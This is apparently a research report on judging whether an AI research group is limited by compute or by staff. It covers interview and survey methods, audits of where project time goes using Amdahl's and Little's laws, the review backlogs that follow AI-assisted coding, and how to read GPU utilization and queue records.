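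Her answers also show that the logarithm rule can understate the gain from a small purchase. The rule gives elasticities of 0.26 for staff and 0.14 for compute, but these are averages over a whole doubling, and with complements this strong most of the gain comes early. According to the formula, the first 10 percent of extra compute would raise her output by 3 percent, and the other 90 percent would add only 7 percentage points. For a small purchase, the elasticities are 0.57 for staff and 0.36 for compute. The gains per dollar are nearly equal, so she should buy some of each. For the head of the first group, the correction only changes the elasticities from 0.32 and 0.58 to 0.33 and 0.59, because her inputs replace each other fairly well.

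### Why ask about ten times the compute

The two managers' answers about doubled compute, 1.5 and 1.1, are close enough that a difference in temperament could explain them. Their implied answers about tenfold compute, 3.65 and 1.11, are too far apart for that. An analyst therefore learns more about substitution by asking directly about ten times the compute than by asking about a doubling, and the answer also checks the formula. Suppose the head of the first group says that ten times the compute would bring perhaps 1.6 times the output. This contradicts her earlier answers, which imply 3.65 times. She may be unable to think of more useful experiments somewhere beyond the doubling, in which case the assumption of constant elasticity is wrong and she should not base a large purchase on it.

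The drawback is that a tenfold increase is harder to judge from experience. A group of 40 may remember going from 256 accelerators to 512, but nobody in it has worked with 5,120.

The best-known answer to a tenfold question came from a March 2024 episode of the Dwarkesh Podcast. Dwarkesh Patel asked Sholto Douglas, who worked on Google's Gemini models, how much more effective he would be with ten times the chips for experiments. Douglas guessed that the Gemini program would be "maybe five times faster with 10 times more compute". That is an elasticity of log 5 / log 10, or 0.70, rather than the 0.5 Patel stated, presumably after dividing five by ten. It is higher than the invented group's 0.58 and implies that doubling compute would make the program about 1.6 times as fast.

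Douglas was guessing offhand about a whole program (he added "or something like that"), and he had mostly worked on making models run efficiently. He also said the program had two limits, compute and taste, meaning judgment about which experiments to run. He argued that if the program lacked people, Google could have moved hundreds or thousands of its engineers onto it, and he treated the difficulty of doing so as an organizational problem. Trenton Bricken, who worked on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, then said that his own team's big bottleneck was talented engineers.

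Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* quotes Douglas's guess to support the claim that AI laboratories are limited by compute for experiments and not by researchers. Bricken's reply makes that claim hard to accept for laboratories in general, though it may well have been true of Gemini's pretraining work, where experiments are very large.

Asking about unlimited compute goes too far in the other direction. For *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at three AI conferences in the summer of 2018 and received 164 complete responses. They asked how much AI progress would speed up if all researchers had unlimited computing resources, and 51.2 percent of respondents expected the pace to at least double.

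This favors compute only weakly, though it is often read as a vote for it. Nearly half of the respondents thought that even infinite compute would not double the pace. Nobody can convert the answers into elasticities either, because they don't correspond to a finite increase in compute. The survey page also showed respondents an OpenAI chart in which the compute used to train milestone systems doubled every 3.5 months, which may have encouraged them to think of compute as what drives progress.

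### Thirty copies of every employee

The opposite thought experiment makes labor abundant. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports interviews from March 2024 with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. Interviewers asked them to imagine that 30 AI copies replaced each person at the company, with every copy as skilled as the original and thinking 30 times as fast, for 900 times the cognitive labor. Compute for experiments and training would keep growing at its recent rate. The copies would run on additional chips, so the interviewees didn't have to guess how much experimental compute the copies used up.

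The interviewers began with a real project that had taken the researcher at least a month. They asked how long it would have taken in the imagined world and what would have stopped it from going faster. For every obstacle, they asked whether abundant labor could get around it. They then turned to AI progress as a whole and asked how long it would take to achieve what would normally take 3, 10 or 30 years.

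| Researcher | Speed-up of one past project | Overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% faster | 3 years' worth in 2; 10 in 4 or 5; 30 in 10 |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years' worth in 18 months |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, possibly far more | 60 years' worth in 3 |
| 4 | 10 times | 3 years' worth in 0.3; 10 in 3 or 4 |
| 5 | No estimate | 3 years' worth in 1; 10 in 1 or 2 |

Forethought summarizes the overall estimates as 2 to 20 times faster, though one answer, three years of progress in two, is lower. For a 900-fold increase in labor, a speed-up of 2 corresponds to an average elasticity of 0.10 and a speed-up of 20 to 0.44. The invented group's formula predicts about 5.4 times the output for 900 times the staff, which is within that range. The second manager's formula, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.18, gives only 1.2 times, less than any of the five researchers expected. The comparison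 is loose, since 30 copies at 30 times the speed are not the same as 900 employees, but it suggests that none of the five thought research needs compute and labor in fixed proportions.

Most respondents said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said more labor would not help enormously because their experiments were already backlogged. Analysts should be careful about treating run time as compute, because more accelerators let a group run more experiments side by side but shorten a single experiment only as far as the work can be split between chips. If every decision has to wait for a three-week run, that wait may remain the limit however much compute the group buys.

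The five researchers disagreed most about how far labor could stretch the compute they had. One estimated that experiments would go 5 percent faster if none ever had a bug, while two others estimated two to five times faster. One put the gain from better allocation of people and chips between teams at 5 percent, and another put it at 10 to 100 times but stressed how uncertain that was. These disagreements explain much of the spread in the totals. Part of the difference is probably that the researchers had different scales of work in mind. They said that coding time usually limits small experiments, while large ones depend on compute, and that some techniques work only at large scale, so small experiments cannot always replace large ones.

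One interviewee also doubted that output would scale smoothly with extra workers, because they might create work for one another, such as reviewing each other's code. This is a good reason for the invented group's head to expect only 1.25 times the output from 80 researchers.

The sample was small, with five people from the interviewers' own networks, and Forethought believes that they best represent researchers who expect fairly quick AI progress. They also answered before coding agents did much of a researcher's work. Someone who now runs several agents every day has some experience of abundant labor and might give a more informed answer.

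### Imagining half as much

Questions about loss ask respondents how much worse off they would be with less of a resource. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) included several of these questions for researchers who had published at two major machine learning conferences. Of about 4,271 invited, 738 responded, each to a random subset of the questions. The loss questions asked them to estimate how much less AI capabilities would have progressed over the past decade with less of a given resource.

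The median estimates were that progress would have been 25 percent lower with half the researcher effort, 35 percent lower with half the funding, and 50 percent lower with half the work on training datasets. The median estimate for half as much algorithmic progress was also a 50 percent reduction, but this isn't comparable to the others because algorithms are a product of research. If hardware costs had fallen by a factor of 5 instead of 20, the median estimate was 60 percent less progress.

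The estimated loss is largest for hardware, but the hardware question also describes a larger change. Hardware would have ended up four times as expensive as it really was, and a fourfold change should cause a larger loss than a halving. An analyst can put the answers on one scale by converting each into an elasticity. For researchers, a 25 percent loss from a halving implies an elasticity of 0.42, and the funding answer implies 0.62. For hardware, a 60 percent loss implies 0.66 if compute had been a quarter of its actual level throughout. However, prices would have diverged gradually, so the average shortfall would have been smaller, perhaps twofold, which would make the elasticity 1.3.

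Hardware still has a larger estimated effect than researchers, but how much larger depends on an assumption that the question left open. The answers are also hard to reconcile. Halving funding should roughly halve both people and compute, so the elasticity for funding should be about the sum of the other two. If researchers account for 0.42 of funding's 0.62, only 0.2 remains for compute and everything else money buys, far below the hardware figure. Different people answered different questions, and cheaper hardware helps people who never received research funding, but these reasons may not explain the whole gap. A group that asks the same people all the questions can at least point out any contradiction to them.

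A deeper problem with relying on losses is that two groups can lose similar amounts of output when compute is cut but gain very different amounts when it is added, so learning whether more compute would help requires asking about more. The formula predicts that halving the compute would cut output by 34 percent in the invented group and by 37 percent in the second manager's group, whose inputs barely replace each other. The two managers would therefore give nearly the same answer about losing compute, but ten times the compute would more than triple the invented group's output and add 11 percent to the second group's.

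If a group would lose little from a cut in compute and gain little from an increase, it has compute to spare. When its experiments took 400 accelerator-hours, the invented group could have lost half its accelerators and still finished as many experiments. A large loss with a small gain suggests that a group's staff and compute are in balance, so adding one without the other would help little.

### How to put the questions

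The question should specify a period, because the effect of more resources changes over time. Forty new researchers would slow the existing forty down for months, but over three years the group would reorganize around them. In Forethought's interviews, the answers changed with the horizon, though not always in the same direction. Researcher 4 expected a tenfold speed-up over three years' worth of progress but only about threefold over ten, whereas researcher 1 expected a speed-up of 1.5 times over 3 years and 3 times over 30. The invented group could ask about the twelve months that begin half a year after the new people or chips arrive. The question should also define output, because "progress" can mean finished experiments to one person and a better model to another.

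The question should specify experimental compute, because a manager who hears "twice the compute" may picture twice as many AI agents and so answer part of the question about staff. If the group uses many agents, a separate question should cover inference compute for research.

Doubling the invented group's accelerators would add 86,016 accelerator-hours a week, enough for 43 more experiments of 2,000 hours each, or about 560 in a quarter. The interviewer can ask the head to list the runs she would launch with them and the decision each could change. She won't list all 560, but if she names 30 good ones and then starts adding runs that only change the random seed, her estimate of 1.5 times the output deserves less weight. For staff, the interviewer can ask for a list of hires, with each person's first project and who would check their work. The same two reviewers may well appear on every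 line.

An interviewer should ask what a team would lose with half its compute or staff, as well as what it would gain with more. People usually find the question about loss easier, since they know their current runs and colleagues and can say which jobs they would cancel. If a team would cancel 50 percent of its runs and lose only 5 percent of its useful results, it already has more compute than it uses well. The answers are comparable only if both questions use the same period and the same definition of output.

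**It helps to ask managers and researchers separately, team by team.** A researcher asked about twice the compute tends to picture only her own quota doubling. Her manager pictures everyone's doubling, with the same people handling twice as many results. Both can be right, and averaging 2.0 from one with 1.3 from the other would describe neither situation. It is better to find out which step the researcher left out. Douglas and Bricken gave opposite answers in one conversation because they worked on different problems, and the teams within a group of 40 can differ just as much.

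Respondents should write their answers down before they discuss them, because the first number anyone says will influence the others' answers. Ranges are better than single figures, because an analyst can run both ends through the arithmetic to see whether the decision changes. Researcher 2, for example, put the speed-up of one project at "2x to 10x". The invented group's decision does not change easily. If the head's answer for compute were 1.3 instead of 1.5 and her answer for staff stayed at 1.25, compute would still yield about 1.7 times as much per dollar as staff.

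The group should also date the answers and keep them to check later. If it gets 128 more accelerators next spring, a 25 percent increase, the head's answers imply about 14 percent more output with the same staff, while the second manager's imply about 6 percent. Company data on spending and headcount offer another check that relies less on imagination, though it requires assumptions about how well companies choose their spending and headcount.

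## Auditing where project time goes and where work piles up

The head of the invented group had to guess how doubling the compute would affect output. Records of past projects don't show this directly, but they do show how many days each step took, which is the most time a faster step could have saved. A group can use these records for two audits. The first sorts each project's days by what the project was doing or waiting for. The second counts the work waiting at each stage each week to find the stage where the backlog keeps growing.

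### Following projects day by day

An analyst in the invented group might start with ten projects that finished in the past six months. She should add three or four that researchers abandoned, because a sample of only finished projects would miss whatever stopped the others. For each project she collects every dated record, including diaries, calendar entries, code commits (saved changes to the code), review requests and the cluster's job log. She then puts each working day into one of five categories.

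| Category | Where the days leave a trace | Resource a large total points to |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Commits, failed test jobs | Researchers' time, or inference compute for coding agents |
| Waiting for a job to start | Job log, from submission to start | Experimental compute, or the way the group shares it |
| Waiting for a run to end | Job log, from start to end | Experimental compute, if the run can spread over more chips |
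| Waiting for review or access | Review requests and replies, emails | Time of reviewers and of whoever grants access |
| Analysis | Diaries, notebooks, drafts | Researchers' time |

Many days contain more than one of these, and a sensible rule is to assign each day to whatever the project's next step depended on. If a researcher tidied old plots while the run that would decide the project sat in the queue, the day counts as queueing. The analyst should also mark the days when nobody worked on the project because its researcher was busy with another one. Otherwise a week spent on another project will look like a week of slow analysis.

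Such days can make up a large part of a project. Perry, Staudenmayer and Votta (1994), in *People, Organizations, and Process Improvement*, had 13 software developers at AT&T keep a daily diary for a year. For each hour, the developers recorded whether they had worked on one particular feature, had been unable to continue because they were waiting for something, or had done other work. They worked on the feature for only 40 percent of the elapsed time. Reassignment to other projects accounted for most of the remaining time, and waiting was least common while they were writing code. About half of their working time went to tasks other than coding, although the project was mainly in its coding phase. The 40 percent comes from one telephone-switching product of more than 10 million lines, so it is weak evidence about an AI research group, but the gap between working time and elapsed time is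 worth measuring anywhere.

### Diaries, logs and memory

People remember badly how long their work took, so asking each researcher how many days the steps took would be quicker but unreliable. *Time-on-task estimation for tasks lasting hours spread over multiple days* (Hart, Warren and Edwards, 2025) compared the hours that 33 students in a programming course reported with logs of their keystrokes. The students overestimated their time on 78 percent of assignments, and the median report was 1.45 hours for every hour worked. Most had believed they could remember accurately. Homework is irregular, and Hart and colleagues suggest that people with a standard working week may do better.

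Recalled weekly hours tend to be more accurate. Studies that check them against diaries usually find a gap of 5 to 10 percent. Walthery and Gershuny (2019) review such studies in *Improving Stylised Working Time Estimates with Time Diary Data* and report that people who work more than 45 hours a week tend to overstate their hours, while people who work fewer than 30 tend to understate them. The error can also go the other way. In *Assessing Physicians’ Recall Bias of Work Hours With a Mobile App*, 18 doctors reported about 12 percent fewer hours than a phone app recorded from their location. An analyst therefore can't correct remembered days by dividing them all by the same number.

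Evidence about scientists is thinner. Ziker, in *The Long, Lonely Job of Homo Academicus*, reports that professors at Boise State University spent 30 percent of their time on administrative tasks unrelated to teaching or research. Interviewers asked the professors every other day for two weeks how they had spent the previous day, and the average week came to 61 hours, according to The Society Pages, a sociology website. In an earlier survey there, 84 percent of faculty put their week at 60 hours or less, according to The Cavalier Daily (2014), a student newspaper. These professors may have underestimated their hours from memory, but the samples differed and neither was large or clearly representative. The size of the interview sample is also uncertain. The Society Pages reports 16 professors and a conference abstract, *Time Distribution of Faculty Workload at Boise State University* (2014),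 reports 30, though both give 166 days of data.

Logs don't depend on memory, but they miss work that leaves no trace. *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, by Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues, describes a system at Google that groups an engineer's actions into sessions when they concern the same task and come within ten minutes of each other. The researchers compared the results with one-day diaries from 25 engineers. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, the two matched at 0.81 for reviewing code and 0.69 for writing it, but only 0.45 for development time as a whole. Some engineers had used unlogged tools or done two things at once. Some had also forgotten to write tasks down, so the diaries were partly wrong as well.

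Commits have become a weaker record of when people work, because coding agents can commit code while their users sleep. It is probably best to draft each timeline from the logs and then have the researcher correct it in a half-hour conversation. For projects still under way, a short daily diary is better. The AT&T developers spent two or three minutes a day on theirs. At three minutes each, the 40 people in the invented group would spend a total of 10 hours a week on diaries, or 0.6 percent of their time.

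Diaries and logs need the same protection as interview notes. Perry and colleagues stored entries under codes that only the researchers could link to names. Participants could withdraw or ask the researchers not to record something. Jaspan and colleagues keep individual data out of performance reviews, avoid collecting the content of people's work, and delete individual records after three years.

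### How much a faster step can gain

Suppose one of the invented group's projects took 30 working days: 9 of engineering, 4 waiting in the queue, 6 watching runs, 3 waiting for review and 8 of analysis. If new accelerators removed the queue, the project would take 26 days, so removing the queue could make it at most 1.15 times as fast (30/26). Halving the engineering time would save 4.5 days and make it 1.18 times as fast.

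This is an application of Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 to describe how much parallel processors can speed up a program. If a step takes a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of:

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Engineering takes 30 percent of the project, so doubling its speed would speed up the whole project by a factor of 1/(0.7 + 0.15), or 1.18. Even infinitely fast engineering would give a factor of only 1/0.7, or 1.43, because the other 21 days would remain.

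| Step | Days | Speed-up if halved | Speed-up if removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 9 | 1.18 | 1.43 |
| Waiting in the queue | 4 | 1.07 | 1.15 |
| Watching runs | 6 | 1.11 | 1.25 |
| Waiting for review | 3 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| Analysis | 8 | 1.15 | 1.36 |

One resource can affect several rows. If extra accelerators removed the queue and also halved the time spent on runs, the project would take 23 days and go 1.30 times as fast, a larger speedup than halving engineering time would give. Before comparing purchases, the analyst should therefore work out which rows each would change and what each would cost. Coding agents that halve engineering time may or may not be far cheaper than enough accelerators to remove the queue.

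The table assumes that the steps follow one another. When some overlap, the project's length depends only on the critical path, the chain of steps in which any delay holds up the whole project. Suppose three of the eight analysis days go into evaluation code that must be ready when the run starts, and the researcher writes it while the job is in the queue. The project then takes 27 days. Removing the queue would save only one day, because the run would still have to wait three days for the code. The speed-up falls from 1.15 to 1.04, even though the job log still shows four days of queueing.

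### Running several projects at once

Most of the AT&T developers worked on two features at a time, which Perry and colleagues thought was how the organization coped with blocked work. The group loses less working time to waiting this way, but each project still waits as long as before.

The invented project needs its researcher for 23 of its 30 days if she has to watch the runs. In a year of 240 working days she would finish 8 such projects one after another, or 10.4 if she could fill every day of queueing and review with work on another project. In that case, removing the queue would add nothing to her yearly total, because she already spends those four days on other projects. Halving the engineering would raise the total by a factor of 1.24, more than the 1.18 in the table. For a researcher who never waits idly, shortening the engineering therefore increases output and shortening the queue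 does not, although the two look about equally important in the projects' timelines.

Each time she returns to a project, she needs time to remember where she was and why she chose those settings. Suppose this takes half a day. With two long waits per project, she loses one day and still finishes 10 projects a year. But if the same seven days of waiting came as 28 waits of a quarter of a day each, getting back into the project after every wait would take 14 days, and she would do better to stay at her desk and wait. Long queues are therefore easier to work around than many short delays.

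Half a day is an invented figure, and the time lost probably varies a great deal between people and tasks. *The Work Life of Developers* (2017) monitored the computers of 20 professional developers for an average of 11 workdays and found that they switched activities often and that their work was highly fragmented. The study shows how common switching is, but not how much time is lost to it. A group could compare similar projects with few and many interruptions, or look for the long stretches of uninterrupted work that Brown, D'Angelo and colleagues learned to detect in Google's logs in *Using Logs Data to Identify When Software Engineers Experience Flow* (2023). Google's cross-tool logs also separate what an engineer does from what a program does on her behalf, so an analyst can see whether she changed tasks after launching a long job.

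### Counting the work that waits

The second audit needs much less data. Once a week, somebody counts the jobs in the queue, the finished runs not yet analyzed, the results waiting for review and the pending data access requests, and records how many of each the group cleared that week.

Little's law turns these counts into waiting times. John Little proved in 1961 that the average number of items at a stage equals the rate at which items pass through it multiplied by the average time each one spends there. If 30 results are waiting for review and the reviewers finish 10 a day, a result waits three days on average. The analyst doesn't have to track individual results, and the order in which reviewers take them doesn't affect the average. The law holds only if both figures cover the same items and the pile stays roughly the same size over the period.

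A growing pile means that work arrives faster than the stage can handle it, while a steady pile means only that items wait. Suppose 30 results are waiting for review, 12 more arrive each day, and reviewers finish 10 a day. The pile grows by two a day, so after three working weeks 60 results are waiting and a new one faces a six-day wait. Speeding up earlier stages would not raise the group's output above 10 reviewed results a day.

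The two audits can therefore lead to different conclusions about the same group. Suppose the reviewers are already working at full capacity, and coding agents halve engineering time. Amdahl's law predicts that projects will go 1.18 times as fast if the other steps take as long as before. But if researchers use the time saved to start new projects, reviewers receive about 11.8 results a day instead of 10. After 20 working days, the pile has grown from 30 to about 65, the wait for review has grown from 3 days to 6.5, and a project takes 29 days. Projects are barely faster than before, and the group finishes no more of them. Review took up only a tenth of the original project, so an audit of project time alone would have ranked it last.

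A stage with no work piled up may still be the bottleneck. Researchers may stop submitting work to a stage they know is slow, or the group may let work skip it.

### What happens after coding speeds up

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer announced in June 2025 that engineers should use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. (A pull request is a proposed code change that a colleague normally reviews before it joins the main code.) The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end, the average active developer was writing 2.09 times as many pull requests a month as in early 2025, excluding people with fewer than three active months. He and colleagues compared developers with their own earlier output and with colleagues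 in the same month, and their more conservative estimate is that AI accounts for a 1.46-fold increase.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5-fold, so the number of pull requests per reviewer roughly doubled. The company limited the backlog by letting more pull requests go without human review. The share reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a reviewer's comment fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed automatically rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

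Overall waiting times can hide delays at a stage that some work skips. At the worst point in 2025, the slowest tenth of pull requests took 66 hours or more from first commit to merge, and this figure then fell. But among pull requests that received a substantive human review, the same measure peaked near 114 hours and was still around 73 in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. An audit should count how much work skips a stage as well as how long the rest waits there. It should also treat the first human response as the start of review, as He and colleagues did, because counting a bot's reply, which can come within seconds, would hide the wait for a reviewer.

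Whether review was the binding constraint at this company depends on how much the skipped reviews would have helped. The company kept merging code, and the share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, so on those measures more reviewers would have added little. He and colleagues caution that these measures don't capture production failures or code that becomes hard to maintain. In a research group, where a reviewer's main job may be to decide whether a result is true, skipping the review could easily do more harm.

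Code closer to AI research shows a less dramatic change. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers open-source repositories from 224 organizations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. Throughout the period, people other than the author reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests with no trace of AI use. The rate was typically 8.1 percentage points lower for pull requests with such traces, but the gap disappears when the data are weighted by contributor, so a few very active people probably account for it. Among people who run fleets of agents, the rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024 to below 30 percent. Their rate was already low before agents were in use, so agents can't explain all of the difference.

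Release may be a slow stage too. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers from a year earlier, in data on more than 100,000 GitHub users. After developers had adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own, their output had grown by very different factors:

| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
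|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent. Under Amdahl's law, making a step 2.8 times as fast speeds up the whole process 1.3-fold if that step took 36 percent of the original time. Demirer and colleagues instead fit a model in which each stage combines the previous stage's output with human effort. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between the two, so even unlimited code would raise releases by only a limited amount. Other explanations are possible, since developers may put more changes into each release, and lines of code are a poor measure of work when a machine writes them. Across four app marketplaces, the number of new apps rose but their total use did not, so some of the extra output may have had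 little value.

People also slow agents' work partway through tasks. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that, by mid-August, the company's research organization was getting 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labor. Agents increasingly succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, but over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and become the important bottlenecks. It also reports a record number of experiments per active experimenter in August, but its compute had grown substantially too, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from agents.

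Those figures count interventions but don't include how long agents waited for them, which a group can measure itself. In the invented group, the analyst could count the agent sessions waiting for a reply at a few random moments each day. If 20 sessions are waiting on average and researchers answer 80 in an eight-hour day, the average wait is two hours by Little's law. If that wait keeps growing while the job queue stays the same length, the group is probably running short of researchers' attention, and more inference compute would mostly add to the sessions waiting for an answer.

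## Reading accelerator utilization and queue records

A project's timeline gives the number of days its jobs spent in the queue, but not what the accelerators were doing in the meantime. An analyst can find that out from two sets of records that many clusters already collect. The scheduler, the program that assigns accelerators to jobs, logs how many chips each job asked for, when it started and how it ended. A monitoring tool samples how busy each chip is. The figures are easy to misread because "utilization" can mean several different measures, and the same cluster can score 99 percent on one and 40 percent on another.

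### From reserved chips to usable results

The allocation rate is the share of accelerators that jobs have reserved. The scheduler reports it directly, but it is a poor guide to how much work the accelerators do. Most research clusters give a job sole use of its chips until it ends, so a researcher who reserves eight GPUs and leaves them idle raises the allocation rate as much as one who trains a model on all eight.

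Dashboards often show the utilization figure from nvidia-smi, a command-line tool for NVIDIA's GPUs. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of time in the last sample period during which at least one kernel (a program that runs on the GPU) was running. A sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. The figure can therefore be 100 percent even when the kernels use only a small part of the chip.

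An A100 GPU has 108 streaming multiprocessors (SMs), the units that carry out its computations. In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) ran a kernel that loops forever and varied how many SMs it occupied. A job that keeps only one SM busy, 0.9 percent of the total, can read as 100 percent in nvidia-smi because a kernel is running the whole time.

SM activity corrects this error. NVIDIA defines it as the fraction of time in which at least one warp (a group of threads that run together) was active on an SM, averaged over all SMs. The looping job would score 0.9 percent. A score of 50 percent can mean that half the SMs were busy all the time or that all of them were busy half the time. SM activity can still overstate how much work the chip is doing, because an active warp may be waiting for data. The Kempner Institute's *DCGM Metrics Reference* therefore also covers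 the activity of the chip's memory and of its tensor cores, which do the matrix arithmetic in language models. A chip with busy SMs and idle tensor cores is probably doing little of the arithmetic that training consists of.

For large training runs, engineers also calculate the share of peak arithmetic, which is the number of operations the model needed per second divided by the chip's theoretical maximum. Konishi, Tsubouchi and Tsuruta (2026), in *SAKURAONE*, ran a standard training benchmark on a Japanese cluster of 800 H100 GPUs. With 256 GPUs, each reached 38.3 percent of its peak, although the GPU they profiled was computing for 81.7 percent of each training step and idle for only 1.9 percent. With 512 GPUs and a larger batch, the computing share fell to 78 percent while the share of peak rose to 41.2 percent. With 768 GPUs, the share of peak was 35.9 percent. A manager who treats the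 unused 62 percent of peak as waste will look for savings that don't exist. Comparing a run with similar runs is more useful, as long as they use the same peak, since a chip's theoretical peak depends on the number format.

The remaining measure is the share of accelerator time that went to runs with a usable result. Schedulers record whether a job completed, failed or was canceled, but this doesn't show whether its result was usable. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Scheduling for GPU Clusters with Large Language Models*, compared records from Microsoft, SenseTime and Shanghai AI Laboratory and found that completed jobs used only about 20 to 50 percent of GPU resources. The rest was not all waste. On the Japanese cluster, canceled jobs took 73.5 percent of GPU time during a project to train medical language models. Konishi and colleagues explain that researchers often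 set a generous maximum length, watch the results, and stop the run once it has converged or become unproductive. Failed jobs made up 16.9 percent of the total but took only 0.3 percent of GPU time, because most failed early.

A completed job can also waste time. *Analysis of Large-Scale Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters for DNN Training Workloads* (Jeon, Venkataraman and colleagues, 2019) examined the training loss of about 2,500 jobs at Microsoft. Around three quarters of the successful ones came within 0.1 percent of their lowest loss in the first 40 percent of their passes through the data. On average, successful jobs spent 62 percent of their GPU time on that last 0.1 percent. The improvement may or may not have mattered to the people who ran the jobs.

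Only researchers can tell whether a result was usable. The analyst can draw 60 runs at random, weighted by accelerator-hours, and ask each run's owner whether it supported a conclusion or a decision. Runs that showed an idea to be wrong count as usable, but runs that crashed or repeated an earlier run by mistake do not. If 48 of the 60 were usable, then an estimated 80 percent of accelerator-hours produced usable results, give or take 10 points.

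### Where the invented group's hours go

Suppose that jobs have reserved 90 percent of the invented group's 512 accelerators on average, that SM activity on the reserved chips is 60 percent, and that 80 percent of the active time goes to runs with a usable result. Multiplying the three gives 43 percent. A week's 86,016 accelerator-hours then divide as follows (all figures invented and rounded):

| What happened to the hours | Hours a week | Share |
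|---|---|---|
| No job reserved the chip | 8,600 | 10% |
| Reserved, but not active | 31,000 | 36% |
| Active, without a usable result | 9,300 | 11% |
| Active, with a usable result | 37,200 | 43% |

If the group raises SM activity to 80 percent and the usable share to 90 percent, and leaves the allocation rate unchanged, the product of the three rises to 65 percent, 1.5 times its previous value. At current utilization, the group would need 768 accelerators instead of 512 to get the same gain. The extra 256 would cost $5.6 million a year, as much as 14 researchers. Two engineers working on utilization for a year would cost $0.8 million, so the attempt looks worthwhile even if they achieve only a third of the improvement.

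It is uncertain whether they would, since an average of 80 percent SM activity is ambitious. The comparison also assumes that a more active chip does proportionally more work. A wasteful program can keep every SM busy, so the engineers should check both that the activity figure rises and that experiments take fewer accelerator-hours.

Using chips better raises research output only as much as adding chips would. According to the head's earlier answers, 50 percent more effective compute with the same staff would raise output by about 27 percent. When the group's experiments were small and researcher time was the binding constraint, the same increase would have added nothing. A group can therefore use utilization figures to help decide how to get more compute, but not to determine whether it needs more.

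### What a queue shows

Queueing theory has a simple formula for one server that handles one job at a time. Suppose jobs arrive at random, and their lengths vary at random around an average S. A new job finds N jobs ahead of it on average, and each of them has S left to run (for the job in progress this follows from the random lengths). Its wait is therefore W = N × S. By Little's law, N also equals the arrival rate times the average time a job spends waiting and running, W + S. The arrival rate times S is the server's load ρ, the fraction of time it is in use. Putting these together gives W = ρ(W + S), or

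W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ)

The average wait is 4 job lengths at 80 percent load, 9 at 90 percent, and 19 at 95 percent. The allocation rate is the closest measure of this load, because a reserved chip is unavailable to the next job whether or not its SMs are active.

A cluster that can run many jobs at once has much shorter waits, because a new job can start as soon as any running job ends. The invented group has 512 accelerators in 64 machines of eight. The table shows the average wait, as a multiple of job length, if every job needed the same number of accelerators.

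| Chips per job | Jobs that fit at once | Wait at 80% load | Wait at 95% load |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1 | 4 | 19 |
| 256 | 2 | 1.8 | 9.3 |
| 64 | 8 | 0.3 | 2.1 |
| 8 | 64 | 0.005 | 0.2 |

At 95 percent load, a researcher who runs ten-hour jobs on one machine waits less than two hours, while a colleague who needs the whole cluster for ten hours would wait more than a week. Even if both report their waits accurately, they can disagree about whether the group needs more chips.

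Real waits are often longer than the table's because a few jobs run for a very long time. On the Japanese cluster, 13.6 percent of jobs that used 17 to 32 machines ran for more than a week. For a single server, the wait is multiplied by (1 + c²)/2, where c is the standard deviation of job lengths divided by their mean. If the standard deviation is three times the mean, the wait is five times as long as in the table's top row.

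The formula also shows that a small shortage can produce a long queue. Going from 95 to 90 percent load takes 5.6 percent more chips and cuts the single-server wait from 19 job lengths to 9. As long as the queue stays about the same length, the cluster finishes every job that researchers submit. More chips would start those jobs sooner, but the cluster would finish more jobs only if researchers submitted more. A long, steady queue is therefore evidence of delay, but it is evidence of lost output only where the delay changes what researchers do. A queue that grows week after week is stronger evidence of lost output, because the cluster is not keeping up with the jobs submitted.

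A cluster needs some spare capacity. Raising the allocation rate from 80 to 95 percent increases reserved hours by 19 percent but makes large jobs wait roughly five times as long.

### Why jobs wait when chips are free

Jobs can wait for reasons other than a lack of chips, and most of these are cheaper to fix. Jeon and colleagues were able to separate two causes of waiting in their study of Philly, a Microsoft training service. They analyzed 96,260 jobs from late 2017, when Philly's users mostly trained models for tasks such as image classification and speech recognition. Waits were short by today's standards. In one large group's queue, 10 percent of single-GPU jobs and 25 percent of jobs with more than four GPUs waited at least ten minutes.

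A job can wait while accelerators are free because its team has used up its quota, as could happen at Microsoft, where every group had one. It can also wait because the free accelerators are in the wrong places. Training on several GPUs is much faster when they are in one machine or on a fast network, so Microsoft's scheduler held a job back until it found GPUs close together. In the invented group, 51 accelerators are free on average, but if each is in a different machine, a job that needs eight in a single machine cannot start. When two thirds of the GPUs in Microsoft's cluster were in use, fewer than 4.5 percent of its machines were completely empty.

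| GPUs the job asked for | Delays due to quota | Delays due to scattered chips |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| 5 to 8 | 25.8% | 74.2% |
| More than 8 | 2.1% | 97.9% |

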